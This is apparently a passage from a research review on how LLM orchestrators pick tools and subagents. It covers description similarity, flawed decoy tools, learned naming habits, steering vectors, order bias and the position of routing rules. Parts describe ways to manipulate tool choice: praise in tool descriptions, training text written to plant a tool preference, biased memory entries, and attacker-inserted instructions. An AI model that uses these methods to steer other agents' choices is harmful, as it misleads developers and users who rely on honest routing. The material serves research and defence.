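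### How much of the choice can researchers explain?

Blankenstein and colleagues also tried to predict each tool's popularity from seven features. Two measured how close in meaning the requests were to the tool's descriptions on RapidAPI, which has one for each operation and one for the package it belongs to. The other five were the tool's age, the length of its name and description, the number of parameters, how easy the text was to read, and the number of promotional words.

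The best predictor of a tool's popularity was the similarity between its operation's description and the requests. The correlation was 0.41 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemini. For GPT-4.1 mini it was 0.11, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 50 tools. None of the other five features correlated reliably with popularity in these three models.

All seven features together left most of the variation in popularity unexplained. The team fitted a linear regression for each model, and the $R^2$, the share of that variation the features account for, ranged from 0.143 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.387 for ToolLLaMA. These figures overstate how much the features explain, because with 50 tools, seven columns of random numbers would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.14 on average. The GPT-4.1 mini result is therefore about what chance would produce. ToolLLaMA's regression fitted best, but it gave similarity to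 the package description a negative weight, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply pick the closest match. More flexible statistical models often predicted popularity worse than a constant guess.

Promotional words had no reliable correlation with popularity among the RapidAPI tools, although praise had a large effect in Wang's experiments. Wang added four kinds of praise to one of two otherwise matched descriptions. The RapidAPI tools differed in many ways, and counting words such as "efficient" and "robust" is a crude measure of promotional language. With so few tools, a regression could easily miss an effect that an experiment detects.

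Similarity between the request and the description matters, and the scrambling experiments support the idea that descriptions influence the choice. But similarity alone doesn't let a developer reliably predict which tool the orchestrator will choose.

### Rewording the system prompt

A developer's system prompt can change which tools a model favors even when it doesn't mention any tool. Blankenstein and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 with their original system prompt, a lightly reworded version, and one with a different structure. The changes strengthened the existing favorite in some groups of tools, drastically redistributed the calls in others, and had little effect in the rest. Under all three prompts, the model still chose some tools more often than others.

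None of these prompts contained a routing rule, so the result doesn't show that rules fail. But it complicates testing a rule by adding it to the prompt and measuring how the choices change. If ordinary rewording can shift the choices, some of that change may be unrelated to the rule's meaning. In the login case, a developer could also test a sentence of similar length that doesn't mention `general-helper`, and credit the rule only with any shift beyond the one that sentence causes.

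Changing the sampling settings didn't remove the preferences either. Raising GPT-3.5's temperature from 0 to 2, which makes its output more random, lowered a combined measure of tool and position bias from about 0.35 to 0.285. Larger Qwen3 models were less biased than smaller ones on the same measure. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its sensitivity to wording may not be typical of current orchestrators.

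### Isn't this what descriptions are for?

A developer could reasonably reply that an orchestrator is supposed to choose by description, since vendors tell developers to write descriptions for that purpose. A tool with well-explained parameters is easier to call correctly, so a model that prefers it is using good evidence. If five weather services can all answer a request, no choice among them is wrong, and a model that always called the same one could still answer every request despite having the highest possible bias score.

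This reply is right about much of the evidence so far. An even split is a standard of fairness for a marketplace where providers earn money per call, the setting that concerned Blankenstein and colleagues. A developer with three subagents has no reason to want the work spread evenly, but does care whether metadata can lead the orchestrator to choose the wrong tool for the job.

In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) planted plausible but unsuitable tools among 12 real ones and gave eight models 120 tasks. The average share of a task's tool calls that went to planted tools was 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, 3.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17.8% for GPT-5.2, 31.1% for GPT-4.1 and 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

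For each of the six kinds of planted tool, the table gives the share of tasks in which a model called at least one tool of that kind when one was present. The figures are averages over the six models that ran on their providers' servers.

| What was wrong with the tool | Did the metadata disclose it? | Six hosted models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated abilities | No | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |
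| Needed a login | No | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Covered too narrow a case | Yes | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Returned old data | Yes | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Was an outdated version | Yes | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Required an input the model didn't have | Yes | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |

In Anand and Chattaraj's results, the hosted models rarely chose a flawed tool when its text or parameters showed the problem. They chose flawed tools more often when the metadata hid the problem or made the tool sound better than it was. The paper doesn't group the flaws this way itself. The tool that returned old data best separates the effect of names from that of descriptions, because its name resembled the real tool's and only its description revealed the flaw. A model that matched only names would often have called it, but the hosted models called it in about one task in fifty.

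Choices based on exaggerated abilities are harder to judge. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometers, GPT-4.1 called a converter that advertised "research-grade" power instead of the ordinary one. The task didn't need that power, but the prompt gave no sign that the claim was false, and some people would also pick the better-sounding tool. The planted tools did lower some models' success rates. GPT-5.2's fell by 11 points, while the two Claude models showed no significant change.

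Wang provides a clearer case of error, because the descriptions contained everything the models needed to choose correctly. The praised tool's description stated a limit that was too small for the request. GPT-5.4-nano chose that tool in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it, and GPT-5.4-mini chose it in 0% and 21%. In one task, the user needed to handle a 300 MB file, and the tools' limits were 5 MB and 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time even without praise, and 80% of the time with it.

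Praise had no such effect on the two GPT models when the limit was a region or a language. Neither model ever chose a weather tool that covered only the United States for a forecast in Nairobi, however strongly the tool's description praised it. In an exploratory test of the same kind, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked a promoted tool with the wrong coverage in 18% of trials. Praise led the GPT models to make errors mainly when they had to compare numbers to check the limit, and the effect was larger when the units differed or the shortfall was small.

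Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in their email experiments. They gave one of two tools an extra field for copying in another recipient. The models chose that tool about half the time when the request didn't ask for a copy, but all five chose it in every valid trial when the request did, even when it was listed second. When the tool's main recipient field was named `recipient_id`, however, three of the models chose it in only 53 to 67% of trials. A misleading field name could therefore undo much of the effect of a requirement that only one tool could meet.

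In the login case, suppose that only `general-helper` has permission to edit the login files and that neither description mentions permissions. An orchestrator that picks `security-auditor` will fail, even though its choice is reasonable given the descriptions. The routing rule is the only text in its context that could have directed it to `general-helper`.

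## Habits learned in training

An orchestrator can also pick a name because of an association it learned in training, or a habit. A habit should show up even when the model has no list to choose from.

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* measured prior strength as the share of a model's repeated answers that give its most common choice. Suppose a developer removes the list of subagents and asks the orchestrator ten times which subagent should add the "remember me" checkbox. If it writes `security-auditor` six times, `frontend-developer` three times and `code-reviewer` once, its prior strength for this request is 0.6. Ten different names would give the lowest possible score, 0.1. The score measures only consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong name every time would score 1.0.

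To score habits about parameters, the researchers compared the set of argument names that the model made up in each sample, $P_i$, with the most frequent set, $P_{\text{mode}}$:

$$S_{\text{use}}(q) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{|P_i \cap P_{\text{mode}}|}{|P_i \cup P_{\text{mode}}|}$$

If the most frequent set is `recipient`, `subject` and `message`, a sample with `recipient`, `subject` and `body` scores 0.5, because the two sets share two of their four distinct names.

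### The right tool under another name

To test whether habits lead to errors, the researchers built two matched versions of each of 300 requests. In the aligned version, the correct tool matched the model's habit. In the conflict version, they replaced that tool with an equivalent one that had a different name and a reworded description. The new description was accurate, so the model still had the information to choose correctly. They counted a selection error whenever the model called the wrong tool or one that wasn't on the list.

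This is a limited conflict test because it sets the habit against the tool list and includes no routing rule. The researchers sorted the requests into five groups of about 60 by prior strength. The table gives the share of selection errors in the groups with the weakest and strongest habits.

| Model | Average prior strength | Aligned, weakest | Aligned, strongest | Conflict, weakest | Conflict, strongest |
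|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 8.5% | 7.8% | 26.5% | 89.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.66 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% | 71.2% |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.69 | 5.0% | 5.8% | 18.3% | 79.0% |
| Qwen-9B | 0.71 | 4.2% | 4.5% | 16.8% | 75.4% |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 11.2% | 63.2% |
| Qwen-27B | 0.78 | 2.2% | 1.8% | 9.5% | 60.4% |

Errors stayed below 10% in every group when the correct tool fitted the habit, but rose from each group to the next in all six models when it didn't.

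Across models, however, stronger habits went with fewer errors under conflict. Qwen-27B had the strongest habits on average and made the fewest errors, while Mistral-7B had the weakest habits and made the most. More capable models may name tools more consistently and also be better at using a list that contradicts their habits. Habit strength therefore helps predict which requests a particular model will get wrong, but it's a poor way to rank models.

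Parameter names followed the same pattern as tool names. When the researchers renamed a tool's parameters, LLaMA-8B made up argument names in 8% of calls to the correct tool where its habit was weakest and in 35% where it was strongest. The rate of wrong argument values rose much less, from 8% to 16%. The model usually takes a value such as a date from the request, so habit has less influence on it.

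### Recent models make the same mistake less often

The six models in that test are fairly small or old. A second test included four stronger ones from 2026 and used about 1,000 requests from two tool-use benchmarks. This time the researchers started with the benchmarks' original tool names and made one kind of change at a time. In one condition they changed the tool's name but kept its description, so `send_email` became `msg_dispatch` but was still described as "Send an email to a recipient". In another they kept the name and reworded the description. In a third they left the correct tool alone and added decoys that had familiar-looking names but did a different job, such as `send_email_template`.

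| Model | Original list | New name | Reworded description | Decoys added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 22.7% | 50.4% | 31.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 19.4% | 47.5% | 29.3% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 10.1% | 17.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 9.1% | 13.6% |

Renaming a tool raised the selection error rate of the four stronger models by 16 to 23 percentage points, while rewording its description raised it by only 5 or 6. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, which made the fewest errors, failed to select the renamed tool about one time in five.

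These rates are high for strong models choosing from at most ten tools, and the setup probably contributed to them. All four models answered without reasoning first. An orchestrator that reasons before it delegates might notice that `send_email` isn't on the list, but the test didn't measure how much that would help. The requests were also single messages, whereas an orchestrator in the middle of a task may already have called the renamed tool successfully.

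Of these conditions, the one with decoys is closest to the login case, where `security-auditor` is on the list and sounds right but a different subagent is the correct choice. But the decoys' descriptions showed that they did another job, while in the login case only the rule excludes `security-auditor`.

### Habit, or just a bad name?

`msg_dispatch` is a worse name for an email tool than `send_email`, so some of the extra errors could come from ordinary metadata matching rather than habit. The first test supports this for part of the effect, since even requests with the weakest habits had at least about three times as many errors under conflict. But bad names alone don't explain why errors then rose so steeply with habit strength, which the researchers measured without showing the model any list of tools.

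The researchers also looked for the conflict inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden state $h(x)$ at the last token of the input and estimates the probability that the tool list conflicts with the habit:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot h(x) + b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The best probes used layers somewhat past the middle of each network and were 87% accurate on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 86% on Qwen-3.5-9B. Without the tool list in the input, accuracy fell to about 53%, close to guessing. The probe's score also helped predict errors among the conflict requests. LLaMA got 20% wrong in the fifth of these requests with the lowest scores and 81% wrong in the fifth with the highest.

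The probe might have been detecting only unfamiliar names, so the researchers added a control. For one weather request, the model preferred `fetch_weather_info`. The conflict version replaced that name with `geo_obs_historical`, and the control replaced it with `retrieve_weather_data`. Both replacements changed the spelling by a similar amount, but only the conflict name departed from the model's habit. On LLaMA, the probe's average score was 0.24 for the preferred name, 0.41 for the control and 0.81 for the conflict, so unfamiliar spelling accounts for some of the signal but not most of it.

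The control only partly resolves the original worry, because `retrieve_weather_data` is also a much clearer name than `geo_obs_historical`. The paper acknowledges a related limit. To settle the question, researchers would have to change the strength of a habit without changing the tool list, which is hard to do in a model that has already been trained.

### Letting the model choose the names

Another way to test the role of habits is to rename tools to match them. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) did this for four small models in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*. They gave each model a tool's description and asked it 32 times to name the tool. They then gave the tool the suggested name that had the most near-duplicates among the other suggestions, meaning names only a few character edits away from it.

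With the new names, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool in 68.6% of cases on one benchmark, up from 58.1%. On another, Llama 3.2 3B improved from 43.6% to 60.6% at recognizing that no tool on the list was suitable. Calls to plausible tools that didn't exist fell by 80%. But Qwen2.5-3B got slightly worse at tasks that needed several tools.

The new names might have been clearer as well as more familiar. Two annotators with software engineering backgrounds had also renamed the tools to be more intuitive, which gave Lee and colleagues a comparison. The models did better with their own names than with the annotators' names in 12 of 16 comparisons, worse in three and equally well in one. So familiarity seems to help beyond clarity, though the human names often produced much of the same gain. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, never scored more than 2.5 points lower with the human names.

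A developer could apply the method to subagents by asking the orchestrator to name one from its description. This only works when a subagent's assigned job is the same as its usual job. For example, if `general-helper` is assigned only the login page, the orchestrator could not infer that limit from any natural name for it.

### Why names seemed to matter less before

These results appear to contradict the scrambling experiments in the previous section, where Blankenstein and colleagues found that random names changed a model's choices less than scrambled descriptions did. Here, a new name did several times as much damage as a reworded description.

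The two experiments measured different things. Blankenstein and colleagues used interchangeable tools, so no choice was wrong, and a model could tell the tools apart by their descriptions even without the names. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, only one tool was right for the request, and a call counted as correct only if the model wrote that tool's current name. A model that interpreted the request correctly but wrote `send_email` out of habit would fail.

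The edits also differed. Scrambling a description had a larger effect than rewording it, which is unsurprising because only rewording preserves the meaning. When Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled names, they usually scrambled all five, so no tool gained an advantage. The habit experiments renamed only the correct tool and left the others with ordinary names. The models in the earlier study also wrote a short explanation before each call, which may have let them settle on a name from the list first.

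A tool's description has more influence than its name on whether a model prefers it to other suitable tools, but names matter more when only one tool is correct and the model has to call it. The finding about names is more relevant to an orchestrator that has to follow a routing rule, because the rule makes one subagent correct.

### Planting a preference on purpose

The evidence so far comes from finished models, so it can't show how their habits formed. Blankenstein and colleagues tried to create a habit by training Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text about a single tool, a service that identifies what language a text is in. Another model had written this training data as blog notes, how-to guides, troubleshooting checklists and similar documents, all of which mentioned the tool's name and description often.

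They then offered the model the same five language-identification tools as before, with the same requests and prompts. Before the extra training, it chose the promoted tool in 0.6% of 500 runs. The share was 12.2% after one-third of the training, 12.2% after two-thirds, and 12.8% at the end. The change from 12.2% to 12.8% is well within sampling noise.

Reading about a tool can therefore make a model choose it more often, even if the text contains no instruction to do so. But the effect levelled off early. The tool's final share was still below the 20% it would get from an even split, and the model's initial tendency to avoid it mostly remained.

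The experiment covers one small model, one tool and one kind of training. Companies also train models on successful tool calls, as Anthropic does for its standard tools. Rewarding a model for calling a tool may create a stronger habit than training it on text about the tool. If so, the 12.8% understates how much training can affect tool choice.

### Finding the choice inside the model

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, introduced earlier, goes further than a probe, because its method can change the model's choice as well as predict it. The researchers averaged the model's hidden states over two or three example requests to get each tool's vector:

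$$\bar{h}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_t^{(j)}$$

To predict the tool for a new request, they found the tool vector that pointed in the direction closest to that of the new hidden state. To switch the call from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they added a scaled difference between the two vectors:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_b - \bar{h}_a)$$

In the main experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.7. The researchers applied the change once and then let the model continue normally. If $a$ is `get_weather` and $b$ is `send_email`, a successful switch makes the model call the email tool when asked about the weather.

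The success rates of 56 to 78% given earlier come from the 210 ordered pairs of fifteen tools. Without steering, the eight models named the target tool in at most 1% of pairs. In the three models that the researchers examined most closely, random vectors of the same length switched the choice of tool in at most three of the 210 pairs.

Part of the shortfall arose because steering at the last layer affects only the next token, and four of the tools had names starting with `get`. A request for the weather couldn't be steered to `get_news`, because the model would write `get` anyway and then finish the name as usual. This limit made steering impossible for 45 of the 210 pairs. Steering also worked less well on tools from real services. With newly worded requests, it reached the target in 31 to 53% of trials.

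At the last layer, raising the output score of the target tool's name works at least as well as steering, so the steering vectors might contain only the name that the model is about to write. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* tested this by comparing steering against a direction that only raises that score, layer by layer in three models. Steering switched more calls in the middle layers. The researchers then removed the part of the steering direction that raises the scores of tool names. In the layers where steering had its largest advantage, 92 to 100% of the switches still occurred, but almost none did at the last layer. Some of the choice therefore takes shape before the model starts to write a name.

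#### What a request alone can predict

Predicting the correct tool from a model's hidden states is weaker evidence than it seems, since the hidden states could simply reflect what the request is about. Given only the request, a small text encoder (a model that turns text into vectors) picked the correct tool 87% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 58 to 76% for predictions from the hidden states of three instruction-tuned models. On a second benchmark, where the tools were similar to one another, the encoder scored 75% and the hidden states 43 to 77%.

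A better test uses cases where shuffling the tool list changes the model's answer to the same request, because an encoder that reads only the request can't predict the change. In these cases, only Gemma 3 4B's hidden states clearly tracked the model's own choice. Predictions from them matched the answer for the current order 172 times and the answer for the other order 75 times. The corresponding counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B, a difference too small to meet the criterion the researchers had set in advance.

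The same caution applies to the earlier finding that requests almost midway between two tool vectors are more likely to produce wrong calls. Nearly all the errors came from tool lists where at least two tools had example requests. Whether a list was of this kind predicted errors almost as well as the vectors did, and within those lists the vectors predicted errors little better than chance.

Steering avoids this problem because it changes the call while the request stays the same. It shows that the hidden state influences the choice, but not how much of that state comes from training. The prompts included the tool list, so the steering vectors mix the model's learned habits with information from the prompt.

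### Repairs that strengthen the habit

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested five published methods for reducing tool errors on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B. Three of them retrain the model. Relign teaches it to hold back when unsure, PALADIN teaches it to recover from failed calls, and Gorilla teaches it to use retrieved documentation. The other two, LinSteer and PRISMS, change the model's hidden states as it runs. LinSteer is the steering method just described, and PRISMS intervenes when a detector flags a likely error.

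All five methods cut selection errors on the original tool lists, by 8 points on average, but increased errors when the correct tool had a new name. Gorilla reduced LLaMA's errors from 22.7% to 13.2% on the original lists but raised them from 50.4% to 58.9% on the renamed ones. No method beat the unmodified model when results were averaged over the original lists and five kinds of change. The paper calls this pattern hallucination escape because the errors move elsewhere instead of going away.

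The researchers then repeated the test without a tool list. Every method had raised prior strength, by 0.04 to 0.14, for requests where the model's preferred tool had stayed the same. Across the ten combinations of method and model, methods that strengthened habits more also raised the average error rate more (a rank correlation of 0.96). With only five methods, some other difference between them could still explain this correlation.

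An experiment with LinSteer on LLaMA gives better evidence of cause. The researchers split its steering vector into a part that pointed from weak habits toward strong ones and a remainder. The habit part alone raised the average error rate by 0.9 points. The remainder lowered it by 0.5 points and kept 4.7 of the full vector's 7.6 points of improvement on the original lists. For this method, at least, the harm depended on strengthening the habit, but most of the benefit didn't.

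A developer who fine-tunes an orchestrator on its current subagents could have the same problem. The model might route better until someone renames a subagent, and a test that uses only the old names wouldn't reveal this problem.

### Hiding the names during training

One remedy is to stop the model from learning the names. In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) replaced the function and parameter names in a benchmark with random strings. The performance of xLAM-1B-fc, a small model trained for tool use, dropped sharply, even though the descriptions still contained everything it needed.

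They responded with function masking. During training, they replaced the names of each masked function and its parameters with random strings, and changed the correct answers to match. Because the names are different each time, memorizing them doesn't help, so the model has to learn from the descriptions. They also added 7,500 examples with the correct function removed from the list, to teach the model not to call a function when none of them fits.

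The resulting Hammer models' performance dropped much less when the names were replaced with nonsense. They also did better on benchmarks with unfamiliar naming styles. A model trained with the Hammer recipe, from the same family of base models as xLAM-7B, averaged 85.4 for choosing functions across five test sets, compared with 72.6 for xLAM-7B. The extra examples may account for some of that difference.

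Lin and colleagues varied the share of masked examples while training a small model on one benchmark. With more masking, the model learned that benchmark more slowly but did better on a different one. Masking removes useful information in the names, which makes familiar tools harder for the model to use.

A related method, RoTTuning, trains on altered tool and parameter names. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* included it in a later comparison, where it lowered LLaMA's errors on renamed tools from 50.4% to 35.3% and improved the average. But errors rose by 3.7 points when the description was reworded and by 5.1 points when there were decoys. One explanation is that the model relied more on descriptions after training, making it more sensitive to rewording and to decoys whose descriptions partly overlapped with the correct one. In the login case,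 a model trained this way might be less likely to choose `security-auditor` for its name, but it could still choose an agent because its description mentions logins.

### Turning attention back to the list

The paper's own remedy, EscapeGuard, leaves the habit in place and tries to make the tool list count for more. It runs the probe on each request and intervenes only if the conflict score $p$ is above a threshold $\tau$. It then increases the model's attention to the names and descriptions of the tools. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, and it starts from a raw score $z$ for each token. For the tokens in the tools' names and descriptions, EscapeGuard changes this score to

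$$\tilde{z} = z + \lambda\,\frac{p - \tau}{1 - \tau}$$

The researchers set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.6 and the maximum increase $\lambda$ to 1.8. A conflict score of 0.8 is halfway between the threshold and 1, so it adds half the maximum, or 0.9. This multiplies a token's weight relative to unchanged tokens by about 2.5. Once the model has written a tool's name, a second probe can trigger the same adjustment for that tool's parameters.

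With EscapeGuard, LLaMA's errors on renamed tools fell from 50.4% to 8.6%, and those of the much newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 31.4% to 4.3%. Both models became almost as accurate with the new names as with the originals. The improvement was smaller with decoys, because extra attention to the tool list also means extra attention to the decoys. LLaMA's errors there fell from 38.0% to 24.3%, and DeepSeek's from 20.3% to 14.1%.

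Prior strength barely changed, so the models kept their habits but mostly stopped acting on them. This counts against the strongest reading of the claim that learned associations override the context. The correct name was already in the context, and the models could use it once they gave it enough weight.

Few developers could apply this fix to a commercial orchestrator, because it requires access to the model's internals and new probes whenever the model changes. It might not help with the login rule either, because EscapeGuard boosts only the text that describes the tools. In that case, the boosted text includes the line introducing `security-auditor` but not the rule that favors `general-helper`.

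## List order, prompt position and earlier choices

An orchestrator with no trained habit might still send the checkbox request to `security-auditor` because that subagent comes first in the list, the login rule is deep in a long prompt, or the same subagent handled the previous request. Each of these effects needs a different fix.

### A preference for the first slot

In their comparison of interchangeable tools, Blankenstein and colleagues also measured position bias. They counted how often each model called the tool in each of the five slots, whatever that tool was, and again used total variation distance to compare the result with an even split:

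$$\delta_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i^{\text{pos}} - \frac{1}{5}\right|$$

Here $P_i^{\text{pos}}$ is the share of calls that went to slot $i$. As with tool-level bias, the maximum is 0.8.

| Model | Position bias | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.504 | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.423 | 53% |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.391 | 49% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.336 | 42% |
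| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.325 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.306 | 38% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.168 | 21% |

If DeepSeek's whole surplus went to the first slot, that slot would get about 70% of the calls instead of 20%. The same calculation for Qwen3 235B gives about 37%.

The team rotated the list to separate a preference for a tool from a preference for a slot. If C is at the top of a list of five tools, A to E, a model that calls C might prefer C itself or just the first slot. The table shows what three imaginary models would do as the list rotates.

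| List order | Always calls C | Always calls the first tool | Calls C if it is in the first two slots, otherwise the first tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | C | A | A |
| B C D E A | C | B | C |
| C D E A B | C | C | C |
| D E A B C | C | D | D |
| E A B C D | C | E | E |
| **Tool-level bias** | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Position bias** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

All three models call C when it comes first, so a test with only that order wouldn't distinguish them. Rotation has a weakness because each tool keeps nearly the same neighbors. Blankenstein and colleagues checked this on GPT-3.5 by shuffling the lists randomly instead, and no tool's share changed by more than about ten percentage points.

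Position bias was usually high when the model had no strong favorite in a group of tools, and low when it had one. This is partly a result of rotating the list, which puts each tool in every slot equally often. A model that always calls the same tool therefore chooses every slot equally often and can't show position bias.

In the choice model that Li and colleagues fitted, each tool's score is the sum of a preference for its metadata and an advantage for its slot. The slot therefore decides the outcome only when the preferences for the tools' metadata are similar. Suppose the first of two slots has an advantage of 3. If the tools are otherwise equal, the LLM calls the first one 95% of the time. If the LLM has a metadata preference of 5 for the second tool, it calls that one 88% of the time.

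### List order in newer models

Newer models show the same pattern as the older ones in Blankenstein and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues offered five 2026 models two order-placing tools that differed only in the name of the tool or its server. All five models called the tool listed first in 92 to 100% of trials. When the tools differed in their parameters instead, GPT-5.4 mini chose the one with separate, clearly named parameters 97% of the time and the one listed first only 51% of the time.

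Li and colleagues varied all four metadata fields at once in the email task. For the four models with precise estimates, listing a tool first multiplied its odds of being chosen by 2 to 12, a smaller effect than that of a better parameter name. Real subagents also differ in several ways at once, so this result is probably a better guide to how order affects them than the results from the near-identical pairs.

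Wang found that when two tools had identical listings, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini both chose the first one about 86% of the time. For nano, the gap between how often it chose the first and second tools shrank from 72 percentage points to 47 when the descriptions were equivalent but not identical, and to zero when only one tool covered the place or language in the request.

Models don't always favor the first slot. In Wang's exploratory trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. But in Li and colleagues' order-placing task, the same model chose the first tool every time when only names or descriptions differed. Slot preference therefore seems to depend on the task and prompt as well as the model, so a developer can't correct for it by looking up one preference for each model.

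List order doesn't sway models in every kind of choice. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most agents that chose independently from randomly ordered lists spread their choices almost evenly over the positions, and more evenly than people did, although the agents weren't choosing tools.

In the login case, the names `security-auditor` and `general-helper` suggest quite different jobs, so list order probably matters less than it did in these experiments. It could matter more when a request fits none of the subagents well. Shuffling the list would spread such choices more evenly across the subagents, but it wouldn't make the orchestrator follow the rule.

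### Where the rule sits in the prompt

A routing rule also has a position in the prompt, often among dozens of other instructions. Many studies have examined the position and number of instructions. However, none of the experiments below asked a model to choose between subagents, and most used writing or coding tasks, so they can only suggest how well a model would follow a routing rule.

An early study by Liu and colleagues (2023) found that models answered questions best when the fact they needed was near the beginning or end of a long input, and worse when it was in the middle, according to Kutomanov's review *Instruction Capacity* (2026). *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) looked for the same pattern in lists of ten instructions and found no consistent link between an instruction's position and whether models followed it.

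Position may matter more in longer lists. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues introduced IFScale in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025). In this test, a model writes a business report that must include every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. They divided the error rate for the last third of the list by the rate for the first third. The ratio was near 1 for short lists and peaked at around 150 to 200 words, where models missed later words more often than earlier ones. Above 300 words it fell, because models were missing words throughout the list.

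Those thresholds are out of date. In 2025, the best of the 20 models included 68% of the words when given 500. When Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test in 2026, current models included all 500. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750. A CLAUDE.md file with 50 rules is far below those numbers, but including a word is an easy instruction to follow because the model rarely has a reason not to.

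Kutomanov's own test is closer to routing in form. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini rules that each replaced one word with another, much as a routing rule maps a kind of task to a subagent. The model could follow up to about 37 rules and still make 95% of the replacements correctly. But it is an old, small model, and the text was deliberately meaningless, which removed the kind of association that makes the login case hard.

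#### The effect on a single rule

As few as five other instructions can make a model break a rule it would otherwise follow. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a line-length limit in 99% of its programs when that was the only instruction, but in only 20% when it was given five others as well. Claude 3.5's rate fell from 97% to 2%.

Some studies measure how often models follow every rule in a long prompt, which makes long prompts look worse than they are for any single rule. *AGENTIF* (2025) used instructions for agents and found that models almost never satisfied every constraint once the instructions exceeded 6,000 words. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Kutomanov, 2026) gave five models 10 to 160 rules for writing an essay, in either the system prompt or the user's message. With 80 rules, almost none of the answers followed them all, in either position. But a model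 that followed each of 80 independent rules 95% of the time would follow all of them in under 2% of its answers, so a developer who cares about one rule, such as a login rule, needs to know how often models follow that rule.

#### First or last?

The best position for an important rule can depend on the model. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of a list more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better with later ones. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) reports that earlier work found no effect from a policy's position in a coding agent's instruction file, or from the file's length. That is the closest evidence for a rule in CLAUDE.md, though the policies weren't about delegation.

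Position seems to matter more when two instructions conflict. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested such conflicts in tasks that involved calling tools or writing files. In all 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode, models followed a policy less often when it was at the start of the system prompt than when the same words were in a user's message. Across the study's conflicts, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss models followed the policy more often when it came after the competing instruction. Even then, only 3 of 10 Qwen 3 setups followed it most of the time. The same preference for later text also makes models more likely to follow instructions an attacker has inserted into the conversation.

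An example in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) suggests the opposite. An agent kept timing out because its prompt included an instruction to read a reference file, but it had no file tools. A new rule against calling missing tools, placed after that instruction, fixed two of four failing cases. The other two worked only after the rule was moved above the instruction and a line was added saying it took priority. Since the wording and position changed together, the example can't show which change helped.

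Because these results are so mixed, the only safe way to decide where to put a login rule is to test it in several positions on the model that will use it.

### Earlier choices in the conversation

By the time a user asks for the checkbox, the orchestrator may already have delegated several tasks. Those calls and their results stay in the conversation, where they can influence the next choice.

*Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* introduced TBMT, a benchmark for how a model's earlier tool choices affect its later ones. Most tests of tool bias give a model one request, while TBMT follows its choices over several turns. Once a model had chosen a tool, it tended to choose it again, even after other exchanges with the user, and this sometimes led it to the wrong tool. The researchers reduced this tendency by altering a small fraction of the model's neurons, while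 preserving its ability to make valid tool calls. The tendency to repeat a choice is therefore at least partly separate from the ability to use tools.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that biased entries in an agent's stored memory changed the parameter values that models wrote in tool calls and drew their attention away from the parts of the prompt relevant to the task. In Claude Code, the name of the chosen subagent is a parameter value, so stored notes about past work could plausibly affect delegation in the same way.

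#### When the favorite stops working

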